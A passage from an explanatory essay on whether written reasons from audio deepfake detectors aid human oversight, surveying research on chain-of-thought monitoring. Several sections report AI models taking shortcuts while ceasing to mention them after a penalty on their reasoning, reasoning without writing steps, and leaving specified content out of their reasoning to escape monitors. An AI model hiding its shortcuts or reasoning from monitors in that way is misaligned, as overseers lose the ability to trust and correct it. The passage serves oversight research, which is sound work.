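Human-style reasons could be useful for oversight even if they are incomplete and don't make the detector more accurate. Suppose a detector writes that a speaker takes no breath for 40 seconds and stresses "Europe" wrongly, then concludes that the clip is fake. A reviewer hears two breaths in that stretch, deletes the first reason and has the detector continue from the corrected text. If the verdict changes to "genuine", the reviewer has found the mistaken step. If it doesn't, the verdict depends on the stress on "Europe" or on something the detector didn't write down.

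Developers can also learn from many such cases. If a detector often cites a foreign accent when it mistakes real voices for fake ones, they can add more accented speech to its training data. Reasons in everyday terms are easier to correct than a list of frequencies.

Researchers who monitor general-purpose AI models also depend on the reasons a model writes down. These models often write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading it can reveal an intention to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will escape notice and developers could easily lose this ability. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in 2025, reports that GPT-4o could detect a stronger model cheating on programming tasks by reading the stronger model's reasoning. This could be far more effective than looking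 only at actions and results.

A later OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most leading models are "fairly, but not perfectly" monitorable, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor than short reasoning. This suggests that explanations modelled on listeners' short comments give a reader little evidence of why the model decided as it did.

### What happens when training shapes the reasons

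The main warning comes from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often but kept taking them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions stayed about constant, so the penalty's effect on the reasoning text probably made the model mention its shortcuts less often. The run was small and separate from the models that Google releases.

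Trace training differs because it rewards a model for imitating reasons rather than penalising it for stating them. Google's result applies more closely to the last stage of HIR-SDD's training, in which another language model scored the written reasons. If that judge gave low marks to an unusual reason such as "the pauses are too clean", the detector could score higher by leaving that reason out while still relying on the pauses.

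Leaving the reasons unscored may not be enough. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that rewards can favour motivated reasoning even when they don't depend on the reasoning. Motivated reasoning starts from a wanted conclusion and looks for support. A detector rewarded only for its verdicts could learn to reason this way.

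General-purpose models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

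The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

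OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. The researchers describe measures of these two abilities as imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model.

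Much of this research concerns agents that might hide a plan over many steps. A detector that labels clips has no obvious plan to hide, so findings about deliberate concealment have little bearing on it, and findings about unwritten reasoning matter more. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reports that models have less control over their written reasoning when they need it to answer correctly. Detectors seldom need it, because models that output only a label are often just as accurate. The evidence a detector relies on may therefore never appear in its written reasoning.

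There is some evidence that training can also make written reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their output. The method needs no correct answers and no judge to score the text. Monitoring improved in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and in other models the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

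For a detector with only two possible answers, however, that reward might be too easy to earn. If the detector wrote "monotone" before every "fake" and "lively" before every "real", its reasons would predict its answers perfectly, even if both the reasons and the answers depended on silence. The reward would also have to depend on the recording, so that a detector earned it for writing "monotone" only if varying the speaker's pitch changed its verdict. Developers would need edits that leave no suspicious traces of their own. Software can vary pitch or add room noise much more easily than it can correct "lack of fluency".
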